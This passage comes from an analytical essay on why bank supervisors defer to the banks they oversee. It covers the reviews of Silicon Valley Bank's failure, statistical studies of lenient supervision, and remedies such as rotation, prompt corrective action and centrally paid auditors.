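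American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that the Fed's review blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. Higher rates did cause the losses, and the Fed had an obvious interest in leaving its monetary policy out of the explanation. But higher rates affected every American bank and most survived, and supervisors are supposed to identify the banks that might not.

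### The Fed's review of itself

Fed staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the review in less than seven weeks, overseen by Michael Barr, then the Board's vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns about how quickly the review was done and about the effect of hindsight. Another Board member, Michelle Bowman, complained that it was the work of one member and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*.

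The fourth conclusion has the weakest evidence. It places much of the blame on a shift in policy under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, and relies heavily on interviews with staff, who had reason to say that pressure from above had held them back. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the conclusions about supervisory policy the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous.

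The habits described in the Federal Reserve's review were also older than Quarles's tenure. Its closing chapter acknowledges that David Beim's 2009 report on the New York Fed had already found much the same faults, so the new policy at most added to an old problem.

The Fed did criticise its supervisors in detail on other points. It also released documents that it normally keeps confidential, which let outsiders count how many findings concerned cybersecurity and compare what examiners wrote with how they rated the bank.

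### The outside review of 2026

Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and hired the consulting firm Starling to investigate again. Barr had overseen a review that blamed the policies of his predecessor, Quarles, and the new review has its own problems of independence. Quarles has done work for Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The review might also clear rules that Bowman supported. She voted for the 2019 rules that eased standards for banks like SVB, as senators pointed out in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

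Bowman announced the first findings on 18 September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them personally than risking a wrong action, and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Starling also rejected two earlier explanations. It found that 96 percent of the social media activity about the run came after the failure was inevitable, although the Fed's review had said that social media fuelled the withdrawals. It also concluded that neither the 2018 law nor Quarles had caused the delays.

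Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". The Fed at first withheld the full text. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the report as mainly an assessment of the three earlier government reviews.

Starling's second report followed on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), it found that supervisors had done a great deal without resolving the bank's weaknesses, and attributed this to the division of authority between the Board and the regional banks. Of the four people who had held the vice chair's post or performed its duties, three described its powers as executive and one described them as shared within a federation. If the people in charge disagreed about this, examiners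 could hardly have known whose approval they needed.

CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) adds that Starling considers these problems persistent and not specific to any official or policy. It plans four reports and expects to finish in early 2027.

Starling makes a good case that Quarles was not the only cause, because he left in October 2021 and the most damaging delays came in 2022. But the policy could still have affected supervision after he left, because staff can go on expecting resistance after the person they expected it from has gone. They dropped the memorandum on computer systems in 2021 because they expected resistance. The delay in giving SVB a large-bank team also dates from his tenure. The most plausible account, which combines the two reviews, is that the Fed already had a cautious culture and unclear lines of authority, and the policy after 2018 gave staff another reason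 to wait.

### Changes to supervision in 2025 and 2026

Bowman has reorganised supervision around what she calls material financial risk. In a July 2026 speech, she said "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Federal Reserve has also cut its supervision division by about 30 percent. After Starling's first report, it began requiring examination teams to tell supervision leaders every month about any matter they were unsure whether to act on. Bowman says a further restructuring will give the people responsible for a decision the authority to make it.

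Monthly reports should make it harder for a committee to leave a doubtful case unresolved, but the leaders who read them must also be willing to act. The reports would not necessarily have saved SVB, because Board staff took part in the decision to postpone its downgrade in 2021 and received the team's warning about withdrawals in December 2022.

A focus on material risk would have helped only if examiners had recognised the risk, and they did not consider interest rates a material danger to SVB until late 2022. If examiners must now show that a problem is material before they raise it, the new policy could increase the burden of proof again. The staff cuts are also a risk because the Fed's supervisory staff had already shrunk by 3 percent from 2016 to 2022, while the industry's assets grew by 37 percent. The Fed thought it had probably assigned too few people to SVB.

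### Tarullo's missing principle

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who once led the Board's work on bank regulation, argues that the problem goes deeper than any one policy, because neither Congress nor the agencies have ever said how safe supervision should make banks. The goal cannot be to remove all risk, because banks would then hardly lend. Without a standard, critics can blame supervisors for almost any failure, and supervisors cannot tell in advance how much to demand of banks.

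This mattered less when there were few rules and supervisors themselves decided how much risk to allow. Detailed capital and liquidity rules now settle much of that question. If a bank mostly complies with them, it isn't obvious what more a supervisor should require. Tarullo argues that supervisors should preserve the balance between lending and safety that the rules were meant to strike, and so should step in when a bank's activities undermine the limits on risk, even if the bank breaks no rule and does not intend to evade them.

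SVB's reported capital met the requirements, but recognizing the losses on its bonds would have wiped that capital out. Under Tarullo's principle, this gap would have been reason enough for supervisors to act in 2022, without first proving that the managers were incompetent. Examiners would still have had to decide how large a gap to tolerate and how sure they had to be that depositors might leave.

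Tarullo also doubts that a clear purpose would be enough. Senior officials can't easily observe how well examiners work, so they impose standard procedures, which discourage the judgement that supervision requires. He notes that the failures of 2023 built up under appointees of both parties, and he expects supervision to fail occasionally even under leaders who believe in it. He thinks small reforms would help only a little, and that artificial intelligence may eventually be the best hope. It might find dangers sooner, but late detection was only part of the problem at SVB. The Fed's own analysts had identified the threat that rising rates posed to banks' bonds and deposits, but the Fed could not establish that their work had influenced how its examiners treated the bank.

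## What statistical studies show about lenient supervisors

Silicon Valley Bank, like the earlier cases, became famous because supervision failed. Such cases can show how a supervisor comes to delay action, but not how often close supervision works. Suppose that supervisors leave 100 weak banks alone and 90 of them recover. Anyone who studies only the failures will find ten banks whose supervisors knew of a problem and did nothing, and will miss the 90 that recovered. Economists have tried to avoid this bias by comparing supervisors across hundreds or thousands of banks, including those where nothing went wrong.

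Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors have usually noticed a bank's problems before it fails (summarised in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters*, 2026). Examinations make banks recognise losses sooner, and enforcement actions limit risk-taking and payments to shareholders. Earlier intervention lowers the deposit insurer's costs but also tightens credit. Supervisors knew early on about the problems at Lincoln, Washington Mutual and SVB, so the more important question is what makes them act on what they know.

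Most of the useful comparisons come from banking, where thousands of similar firms file the same reports. This kind of research is much harder in nuclear power and aviation because the United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors and only one maker of large airliners.

### The same bank under two supervisors

Risky banks may choose lenient supervisors, so a simple comparison of strict and lenient agencies would mislead. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors took turns examining under a 1994 law. They alternated every 12 or 18 months on a preset schedule, so there was no particular reason for federal examinations to fall in a bank's bad years. State and federal examiners used the same rules and the same rating scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

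Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. The difference was modest in absolute terms. For every 100 banks, the first federal examination led on average to about 7 more downgrades than upgrades, and the state examination that followed led to about 5 more upgrades than downgrades.

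Agarwal and colleagues interpret the upgrades as state examiners reversing federal decisions. This interpretation is less convincing than the result on downgrades, because state examiners normally conducted the next examination after a federal downgrade, and the bank might have fixed the problem by then.

Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less under federal supervisors, though their lending grew just as fast. Some of these changes began in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for stricter supervision.

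The gap between federal and state ratings does not show whether federal supervisors were right or simply too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states where the gap was larger, and found that a bank with a gap one standard deviation above average was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later. But a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so this test partly uses the supervisors' own ratings to confirm their judgement. A bad local economy might also cause both the failures and the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the published version they wrote only that it "may" do so.

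Before the rotation began, these banks had federal supervision every year. Once it began, they received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the scheme. Halving the number of federal examinations therefore seems to have made supervision more lenient overall, which weakens the case for the arrangement as a cheap mix of thorough and light examinations.

The study covers mostly small banks, whose assets averaged less than $200 million in 1996. The rotation included only banks whose latest rating was 1 or 2. The study is good evidence that supervisors can apply the same rule differently, but weak evidence about how they treat a very large or nearly insolvent bank.

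### Why state supervisors were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues found that the local economy was the clearest explanation for the gap between state and federal ratings. The gap was about 50 percent larger when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent larger when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. State officials apparently hesitated to be strict when doing so could reduce local employment and lending. An official who does this is weighing one public interest against another, which isn't capture, even though the bank benefits in both cases.

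Examiners' skill also mattered. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference.

They found no support for corruption as a cause, but their measures were crude. For example, they used convictions of public officials in each state, which reveal little about bank examiners. They also couldn't rule out an effect of fees. State agencies get part of their funding from fees paid by the banks they examine, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC receive nothing for these examinations. That difference could explain part of the average gap between state and federal supervisors, but comparing states with one another would not reveal it. State supervisors were especially lenient toward larger banks, which pay more in fees but also employ more people and are harder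 to understand. An experiment on how auditors are paid tests the influence of fees more directly.

### Officials who leave for jobs in banking

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators to test two explanations of how the prospect of a private job affects supervision. They wanted evidence that did not start from the anecdotes critics of the revolving door usually cite, about officials who took private jobs around the time of a failure.

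Under the *quid pro quo* explanation, officials go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by one. Under the *regulatory schooling* explanation, they favour strict enforcement and complicated rules, because banks will then pay more for people who know how to handle both. Regulatory schooling could also harm the public, since rules might become more complicated than necessary.

If officials were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect fewer of them to move to private firms when their agency was being strict. Lucca and colleagues compared job moves with severe public enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, by agency, state and year. More people joined an agency when it took more of these actions, and slightly more people left it. A rise in enforcement of one standard deviation went with extra departures of about

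0.040 × 0.068 = 0.0027,

or 0.3 percentage points a year, on top of a normal rate of about 3 percent.

This goes against the simplest version of quid pro quo, but schooling isn't the only other explanation. Banks in trouble with their supervisors need staff who understand enforcement, and would hire them even if no official had planned for it. The study also can't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank. It leaves out confidential findings, which an examiner hoping for a bank job could soften far more easily than a public order. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence on this point "admittedly naïve".

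Investors seem to value former officials. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied financial firms from 2001 to 2015 in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*. On the day a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator as an executive, its shares gained an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Other changes among the firm's top three executives brought no such gain. But the price rise could reflect the official's expertise as well as favours, since shareholders would benefit from either.

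The best evidence for quid pro quo comes from outside banking. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Jeffrey Cohen of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. Commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more often in its favour during their last year in office. Because their votes changed, the industry's hiring of people who had always agreed with it cannot fully explain the pattern. Still, they were a small group of political appointees, and a bank examiner has much less power than a commissioner.

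The revolving door may also weaken agencies by drawing staff away. Of the people who joined a banking regulator in 1988, about 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined 20 years later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. But in Agarwal and colleagues' data, states were stricter where examiners moved into finance more often, perhaps because banks wanted to hire able examiners. Movement into banking alone is therefore weak evidence that an agency has become lenient.

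### What happened when supervision nearly stopped

The Home Loan Bank for the Southwest, a district of five states, moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, mainly for better transport links. Most of its supervision department resigned instead of moving, leaving only two field supervisors to watch almost 500 thrifts. Because the thrifts' condition had not caused the move, economists could use it to study the effects of reduced supervision.

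*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares changes at federally chartered thrifts in the district with changes at thrifts under the same rules in the rest of the country. After the move, risky property investments in the district rose by an extra 3.5 to 5 percent of assets on average, and by more than 7 percent by the end of 1985, a large amount for firms with so little capital. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than others and relied more on accounting devices to make their capital look adequate.

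Texas's oil and property boom could also explain the result, so Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, which both produced little oil, and found a similar effect. They also found that commercial banks that resembled the thrifts and worked in the same places, but had a different supervisor, did not take more risk. This is unusually strong evidence that supervision restrains risk-taking.

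Their estimate of the damage is less certain. They attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the lapse, at a cost of about $5.4 billion, but call the calculation naive. They also found that failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as others to have been short of required capital a year before they closed, which suggests that weak supervision also delayed closures.

The lapse shows that supervision is valuable, but not that supervisors' familiarity with a company is. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to the Southwest for six weeks. They had no prior experience with its thrifts, yet the extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals. Outsiders can evidently achieve a lot when local supervision has been very weak.

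### Whether a nearby office makes supervisors lenient

Supervisors who work near a bank may learn more about it but may also become too friendly with it. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) measured the net effect for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks from Washington and more than 60 field offices. They used internal telephone directories to trace its offices from 1984 to 2014. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so the banks supervised by the small office had not usually prompted the closure.

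Banks took more risk after the OCC closed their local supervisory office, the opposite of what would be expected if local supervisors had been protecting them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) reports that these banks' capital as a share of assets fell by 3.7 percent compared with other banks in the same metropolitan area. A bank with capital of 8 percent would have dropped to about 7.7 percent. Dividends rose by about 10 percent more than at those other banks, so the affected banks were paying the money out, not losing it on bad loans. The effect was larger where the closure added more driving time between the bank and its supervisor. Office openings had the opposite effect, and state-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC did not supervise, did not change.

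The evidence on bank failures is thinner. Failures increased two to three years after an office closed, but the strictest comparison gives only about 3 extra failures per 10,000 banks each quarter, and the result is statistically weak. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage give it some support in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, which found that banks whose supervisory office had closed took more risk and failed more often in the 2008–09 financial crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for losses sooner and had limited large payouts. Columbia SIPA describes a newer study, *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, which found that proximity and on-site examinations make supervisors' ratings more informative.

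On balance, having a supervisor nearby makes banks safer. But all these studies concern distance, and an examiner who drives to a bank for a few weeks isn't in the same position as one who works there for years. Being nearby could also make supervisors somewhat more lenient, even if the net effect is safer banks.

Gopalan and colleagues found that banks that had dealt with a closed office for longer reacted less to its closure, which hints that supervisors grow lenient with banks they have long dealt with. If long acquaintance mainly made supervisors better informed, these banks would be expected to react more. Perhaps the office had already become lenient with them, so its closure changed little. They may equally have been cautious banks that would have behaved well under any supervisor.

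### Forbearance when many banks are weak

Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, followed banks in 21 emerging markets through the 1990s. They estimated how likely a government was to close or take over a failing bank at each point, given that it had not yet done so. Governments were less likely to act when the country's banking system was weak, even after allowing for economic conditions and the risk that one failure would spread to other banks. The effect was stronger for larger banks.

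This resembles the thrift crisis, when the insurer could not afford to close every failed thrift at once, and it fits the pattern Agarwal and colleagues found in American states. It doesn't show why a government waits. The government might be protecting its budget or its reputation, or might sincerely believe that many closures at once would do more harm than waiting.

Whether such leniency helps borrowers depends partly on the period studied. Sean Hundtofte's *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states during the thrift crisis. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, then deeper declines after forbearance ended in 1989. Hundtofte estimates that stricter policy could have prevented the national recession of 1990–91, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from differences between states.

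Stricter supervision can also change how a bank lends. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied banks that moved to stricter agencies after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, Washington Mutual's old supervisor. One version of the paper reports that these banks increased lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent. Correia and colleagues found that earlier intervention tightens credit, but they studied failing banks, and supervisors may be right to restrain lending by such banks.

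### Lobbying and politics

Thomas Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* compared American banks that lobbied with those that did not. Supervisors were 44.7 percent less likely to begin enforcement against banks that lobbied than against comparable banks that did not. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse, so it is hard to argue that they needed less enforcement.

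Lambert used statistical methods meant to account for banks choosing whether to lobby. These methods require a factor that affects enforcement only through lobbying, and whether a given factor does so is always open to dispute. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a short account of his research, concludes that the results fit capture better than other explanations but cannot rule out the possibility that lobbying gives officials useful information. That defence of lobbying would not have helped much at Lincoln Savings, where the supervisors had better information than the senators.

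Elections may also lead to forbearance, even if no bank has asked for it. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) cite research suggesting that elected officials fear losing office if too many banks appear to need intervention.

Brookings researchers counted the enforcement actions of the three federal bank supervisors from 2015 to 2025, according to Banking Dive. Enforcement fell most at the Federal Reserve, although the number of banks it supervised fell least. The timing is consistent with the pressure that Fed staff described after 2018, but banks may also have broken fewer rules. Simple counts cannot separate these explanations without data on how each agency treated banks with similar problems.

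### How well each explanation holds up

A shortage of supervisory staff is the best-supported cause of weak supervision, because the move to Dallas came close to a real experiment. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect from the number of examiners, but they compared ordinary differences between states, not a district left with two field supervisors. Concern for a weak economy or banking system also has good support, with evidence from both American states and emerging markets, and like a staff shortage it can weaken supervision without capture.

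Some evidence suggests that lobbying leads to leniency, but it depends heavily on one study. The evidence that bank examiners go easy on banks to win jobs is still mostly anecdotal, and the broad data point slightly the other way. Self-protection is a plausible motive for leniency and appears repeatedly in the cases, but these studies do not measure it.

Cultural capture has been tested the least. The evidence for it comes mainly from insiders such as those who spoke to David Beim, while studies of closed offices show that proximity usually helps supervision. A fair test would compare the ratings individual examiners gave a bank in their first and fifth years there with those of a newcomer who had the same facts. Supervisory agencies are well placed to run this test because they know which examiners they assigned to each bank and what ratings those examiners gave.

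## Rules meant to keep supervisors independent, and how they have worked

Agencies have adopted most of their protections against capture without first measuring how common capture is. They move examiners between banks, limit which jobs examiners can take after they leave, and have colleagues or a second agency check their decisions. Wills borrows several of these measures for a proposed supervisor of AI companies. Researchers have tested few of the measures agencies use, but they have better evidence for two larger changes: taking some decisions away from bank supervisors by law, and, in an Indian experiment, no longer letting polluting factories choose or pay their own auditors.

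| Remedy | Cause of deference it targets | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating staff | Friendship with the company; reluctance to reverse one's own earlier judgement | Customary, with some indirect support |
| Cooling-off period before an industry job | Hope of being hired | Customary |
| Horizontal reviews and committees | Dependence on one team's view | Customary; the cases point both ways |
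| Second supervisor | Fees; concern for the local economy | A large statistical comparison |
| Protected dissent | Fear of superiors | Customary |
| Published reviews after failures | Secrecy | Customary |
| Prompt corrective action | Political pressure, self-protection and wishful thinking | Detailed records, but no controlled test |
| Central assignment and payment of auditors | The company's power to choose and pay its checker | A randomised experiment |

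### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation brings in examiners who have no friends at the bank and no earlier rating to defend. The New York Fed therefore moves its examiners after three to five years, and the NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years. The evidence for rotation comes from events that resembled it. SVB's new supervisory team found basic faults within months of taking over in 2021, and the outsiders sent to the Southwest in 1986 quickly stopped the thrifts there from taking extra risks. But both groups were also much larger than the ones they replaced or reinforced, so a new perspective may explain only part of the improvement.

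Rotation also loses knowledge. InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B* describes Vineyard, a Californian bank that came under new regulators in 2006, who never learned of a confidential limit already in place. Vineyard kept growing, and its failure in 2009 cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $470 million. A proper written handover would prevent the worst of this, but new examiners could still defer to their predecessors, as SVB's new team did when it held back from a harsher rating.

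Cooling-off periods are meant to keep the hope of a job from influencing supervisors. A 2004 U.S. law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a paid position there for a year after leaving the agency. The law would have stopped Lincoln Savings from hiring the head of the team that examined it in 1986, but it would not have affected Michael Silva's move from the New York Fed to GE Capital.

The studies of examiners' careers have found little evidence that the prospect of a bank job makes examiners lenient, so the benefit of banning them from taking such jobs is uncertain. A one-year ban on working for one bank would be a minor restriction, but a ban of several years across the whole industry could deter able people from joining agencies that already struggle to keep them.

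### Committees and second supervisors

Horizontal reviews and committees bring in people who don't depend on the bank's managers for information or goodwill. But two such groups reached opposite conclusions about Goldman's conflicts policy, each after hearing mainly one side. Outsiders can give a more useful opinion if they see the original evidence.

Committees also make it harder to act. SVB's unfinished enforcement agreement needed the consent of four offices. If each of four offices would independently approve a justified action nine times out of ten, all four would approve it only

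0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66 percent

of the time. In practice the offices talk until they agree, so the cost is more often delay than refusal. A bank that wants to block an action also needs to persuade only one of them.

These problems shrink if supervisors need consent to delay action rather than to take it. American law requires this consent in one situation, when a bank has almost no capital left. The bank's supervisor must normally close it within 90 days, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) explains that the supervisor can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and both agencies document why that would be better.

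A second supervisor can help for a similar reason, because a company then has to win over two agencies. This remedy has the best evidence of the usual ones, from Agarwal and colleagues' study of banks that state and federal examiners took turns examining. In that study, the benefit came from the stricter federal examiners, so adding another lenient agency would have achieved little.

The second agency must also be able to act alone. The Office of Thrift Supervision managed to obstruct the FDIC at Washington Mutual, even though the FDIC had the right to examine the bank. Overlapping supervision costs money too, because banks have to answer two sets of examiners, who may disagree about what to fix first.

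### Protected dissent and published reviews

Several of the cases involved deference to superiors, which rotation does not address. Agencies try to protect staff who disagree, but staff may not use the formal channels for dissent. The three dissenters at Davis-Besse chose not to file a formal objection. Legal protection can also have gaps, as Carmen Segarra found when she sued the New York Fed.

Having every team member write down a view before the meeting might work better, because disagreement would become routine and nobody would have to volunteer it. This would take little time or money, and agencies could easily test it by comparing teams that do it with teams that don't.

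Published reviews of bank failures are meant to reduce the secrecy of supervision. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to review the supervision of any bank whose failure causes a material loss to the insurance fund. The *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, draws on 120 of these reviews. The inspectors general often concluded that examiners had seen the risks and that their agencies should have intervened sooner. The FDIC had reached much the same conclusion in its history of the 1980s.

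Examiners told the reviewers that a bank's strong earnings and capital had seemed to limit what they could do. A review written after the bank collapses does not solve that problem, because the next examiner will face another bank that is still making money. The inspectors general expected the lesson to become harder to apply once banks were profitable again.

Reviews give supervisors another reason to postpone closing a bank if closure exposes them to criticism, as in Boot and Thakor's model. But the law requires a review only when the loss is large, so a supervisor who acts early enough may avoid one.

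### Prompt corrective action: the tiers and the required steps

The 1991 law behind prompt corrective action, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, sorts banks into five tiers by capital and sets steps for each tier. The table gives two of the measures that applied in June 2026, from the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), as later amended. The first compares a bank's capital with its assets weighted by risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The second, the leverage ratio, compares core capital with all assets, unweighted. A bank that misses a tier's minimum on any measure falls into a lower tier.

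| Tier | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | No special steps, though no bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | The bank faces restrictions on deposits it raises through brokers. |
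| Undercapitalised | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days. It may grow only under an accepted plan, and needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business. |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | The agency must take at least one further step, such as making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink, pay less interest on deposits or dismiss its managers. |
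| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity is 2 percent of total assets or less, and the agency must generally close the bank within 90 days. |

The lowest tier uses a measure of capital that excludes goodwill and most other assets that a bank cannot sell separately. The hypothetical thrift described earlier, which met its capital requirement with the help of goodwill and deferred losses, would have fallen straight into this tier. The agencies cannot lower the 2 percent floor, because it is in the statute. They set the other thresholds by regulation, so a bank can still lobby for lower ones, but only in public and for every bank at once.

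Supervisors keep some discretion. The OCC may treat a bank as one tier lower if the bank is in an unsafe condition, or has failed to correct a poor rating for its assets, management, earnings or liquidity. It may not use this power to place a bank in the lowest tier.

### The record since 1991

Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The head of the OCC later gave prompt corrective action some of the credit, but the economy was also strong for most of that time.

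The financial crisis was a harder test. GAO followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without first becoming undercapitalised. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for those that had gone through the process for undercapitalised banks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

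The inspectors general found that supervisors generally took the steps the law required and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. Judged by capital, the measure Congress had chosen, supervisors were closing banks earlier than before. One quarter before failure, the typical failed bank still had equity of 1.76 percent of assets, compared with −1.03 percent for banks that failed between 1980 and 1994. Yet losses rose from 20.6 percent of failed institutions' assets in the earlier period to 25 percent in the later one, although the FDIC warned that the later figure was a preliminary estimate.

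This happened because the banks had overstated the value of their assets. The FDIC had the assets of 190 failed banks valued, and the typical bank's were worth 36 percent less than it had recorded. Equity of $1.76 per $100 of recorded assets covers very little of a $36 shortfall. The valuers assumed an immediate sale in a depressed market, which exaggerates the shortfall, but the actual losses suggest that much of it was real.

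Capital is a late signal because a bank can carry a doubtful loan at full value until somebody makes it recognise the loss. In the 120 reviewed failures, examiners gave banks one of the two worst ratings a median of 275 days before failure, but the banks became undercapitalised a median of only 107 days before. Among 108 failed banks, 20 dropped straight from adequately capitalised or better to critically undercapitalised, leaving no time for a plan to work.

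The trigger also depends on the supervisors it is meant to constrain. Half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst rating had to make material corrections to their financial reports, more often because examiners found problems than because the banks acted on their own. The corrections generally lowered reported capital. An examiner who accepts a bank's optimistic loan values therefore also postpones the mandatory steps, without breaking any rule.

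Supervisors could have acted on the earlier warnings, but how well they did so is disputed. GAO found that over 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year, and that in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action or waited until the final days. The inspectors general were less critical, finding that most of the undercapitalised banks they sampled had received formal orders, usually before capital fell below the minimum. But these orders tended to come after the banks' finances had worsened, which supports GAO's main complaint.

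The comparison of failed banks may understate what the law achieved, because it leaves out any banks the law kept from failing. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay well above the law's triggers, which may have saved some of them. Officials also said that the law helps state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to leave them open, and that the 90 days' notice lets buyers inspect a bank and bid more for it. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence comes from agencies describing their own work.

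The law had no effect at Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. In its last annual report, SVB's parent company reported common equity of about 12 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank needs only 6.5 percent on that measure to count as well capitalised, and the bank itself, to which the triggers apply, had a higher ratio than its parent. Even if supervisors had used their power to move SVB down one tier, it would have been "adequately capitalised", a tier for which the law requires very little. Washington Mutual also failed without ever becoming undercapitalised. Its failure cost the insurance fund nothing, but only because the FDIC arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase.

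### Fixed triggers or discretion

Tarullo points out that nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, which regulation is supposed to limit, so rules have to use substitutes such as capital. A fixed threshold is hard to argue with. A senator can ask a supervisor to be patient with a constituent, but cannot easily ask the supervisor to treat 1.9 percent capital as more than 2 percent. However, a fixed threshold won't be triggered by dangers that the chosen measure doesn't capture. At Davis-Besse, too, the leak stayed far below the NRC's limit.

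Unlike fixed rules, discretion allows supervisors to act on problems that capital ratios don't show, but it also allows them to wait. Examiners noticed poor lending at Washington Mutual and weak liquidity management at SVB while both banks met their capital requirements, and in both cases they delayed acting.

One solution is to add earlier triggers. GAO proposed this in 1991, with a first "tripwire" for unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. The agencies objected that they could not put numbers on things like the quality of management. Congress required numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, then dropped the requirement in 1994 because of concern about the burden on banks. The agencies issued broad guidelines instead and seldom enforced them. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the OCC used its power under the guidelines to demand plans from 21 institutions, and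 the other agencies hardly used theirs.

Earlier triggers would produce more false alarms. In GAO's statistical model, a bank had on average a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year, which rose to 7.8 percent if its share of bad loans rose by one standard deviation. That is a useful warning, but about 92 of every 100 such banks would survive the year. Combining several indicators works better. As of early 2008, GAO's model gave an average failure risk of about 20 percent to the banks that later failed without triggering prompt corrective action, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

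Whether false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Closing a bank on a 20 percent risk would be reckless, but asking it for a plan or stopping its dividends might do little enough harm to justify many mistakes. Drastic penalties can also encourage forbearance. According to Tarullo, the OCC's legal remedy in the nineteenth century for a national bank that broke the rules was to close it, so the agency often let violations pass.

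A sensible compromise would be a trigger that requires supervisors to make a decision but leaves the choice to them. For example, when a bank failed its own liquidity test, its supervisors would have to either act within a month or record why they had not and set a date to review the matter. They could no longer delay by leaving the matter open. The 90-day closure rule already works roughly like this, but only for banks with almost no capital left.

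### The Gujarat audit experiment

Another approach is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required highly polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

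The system's formal safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same plant and allowed the regulator to revoke dishonest auditors' licences. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

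1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
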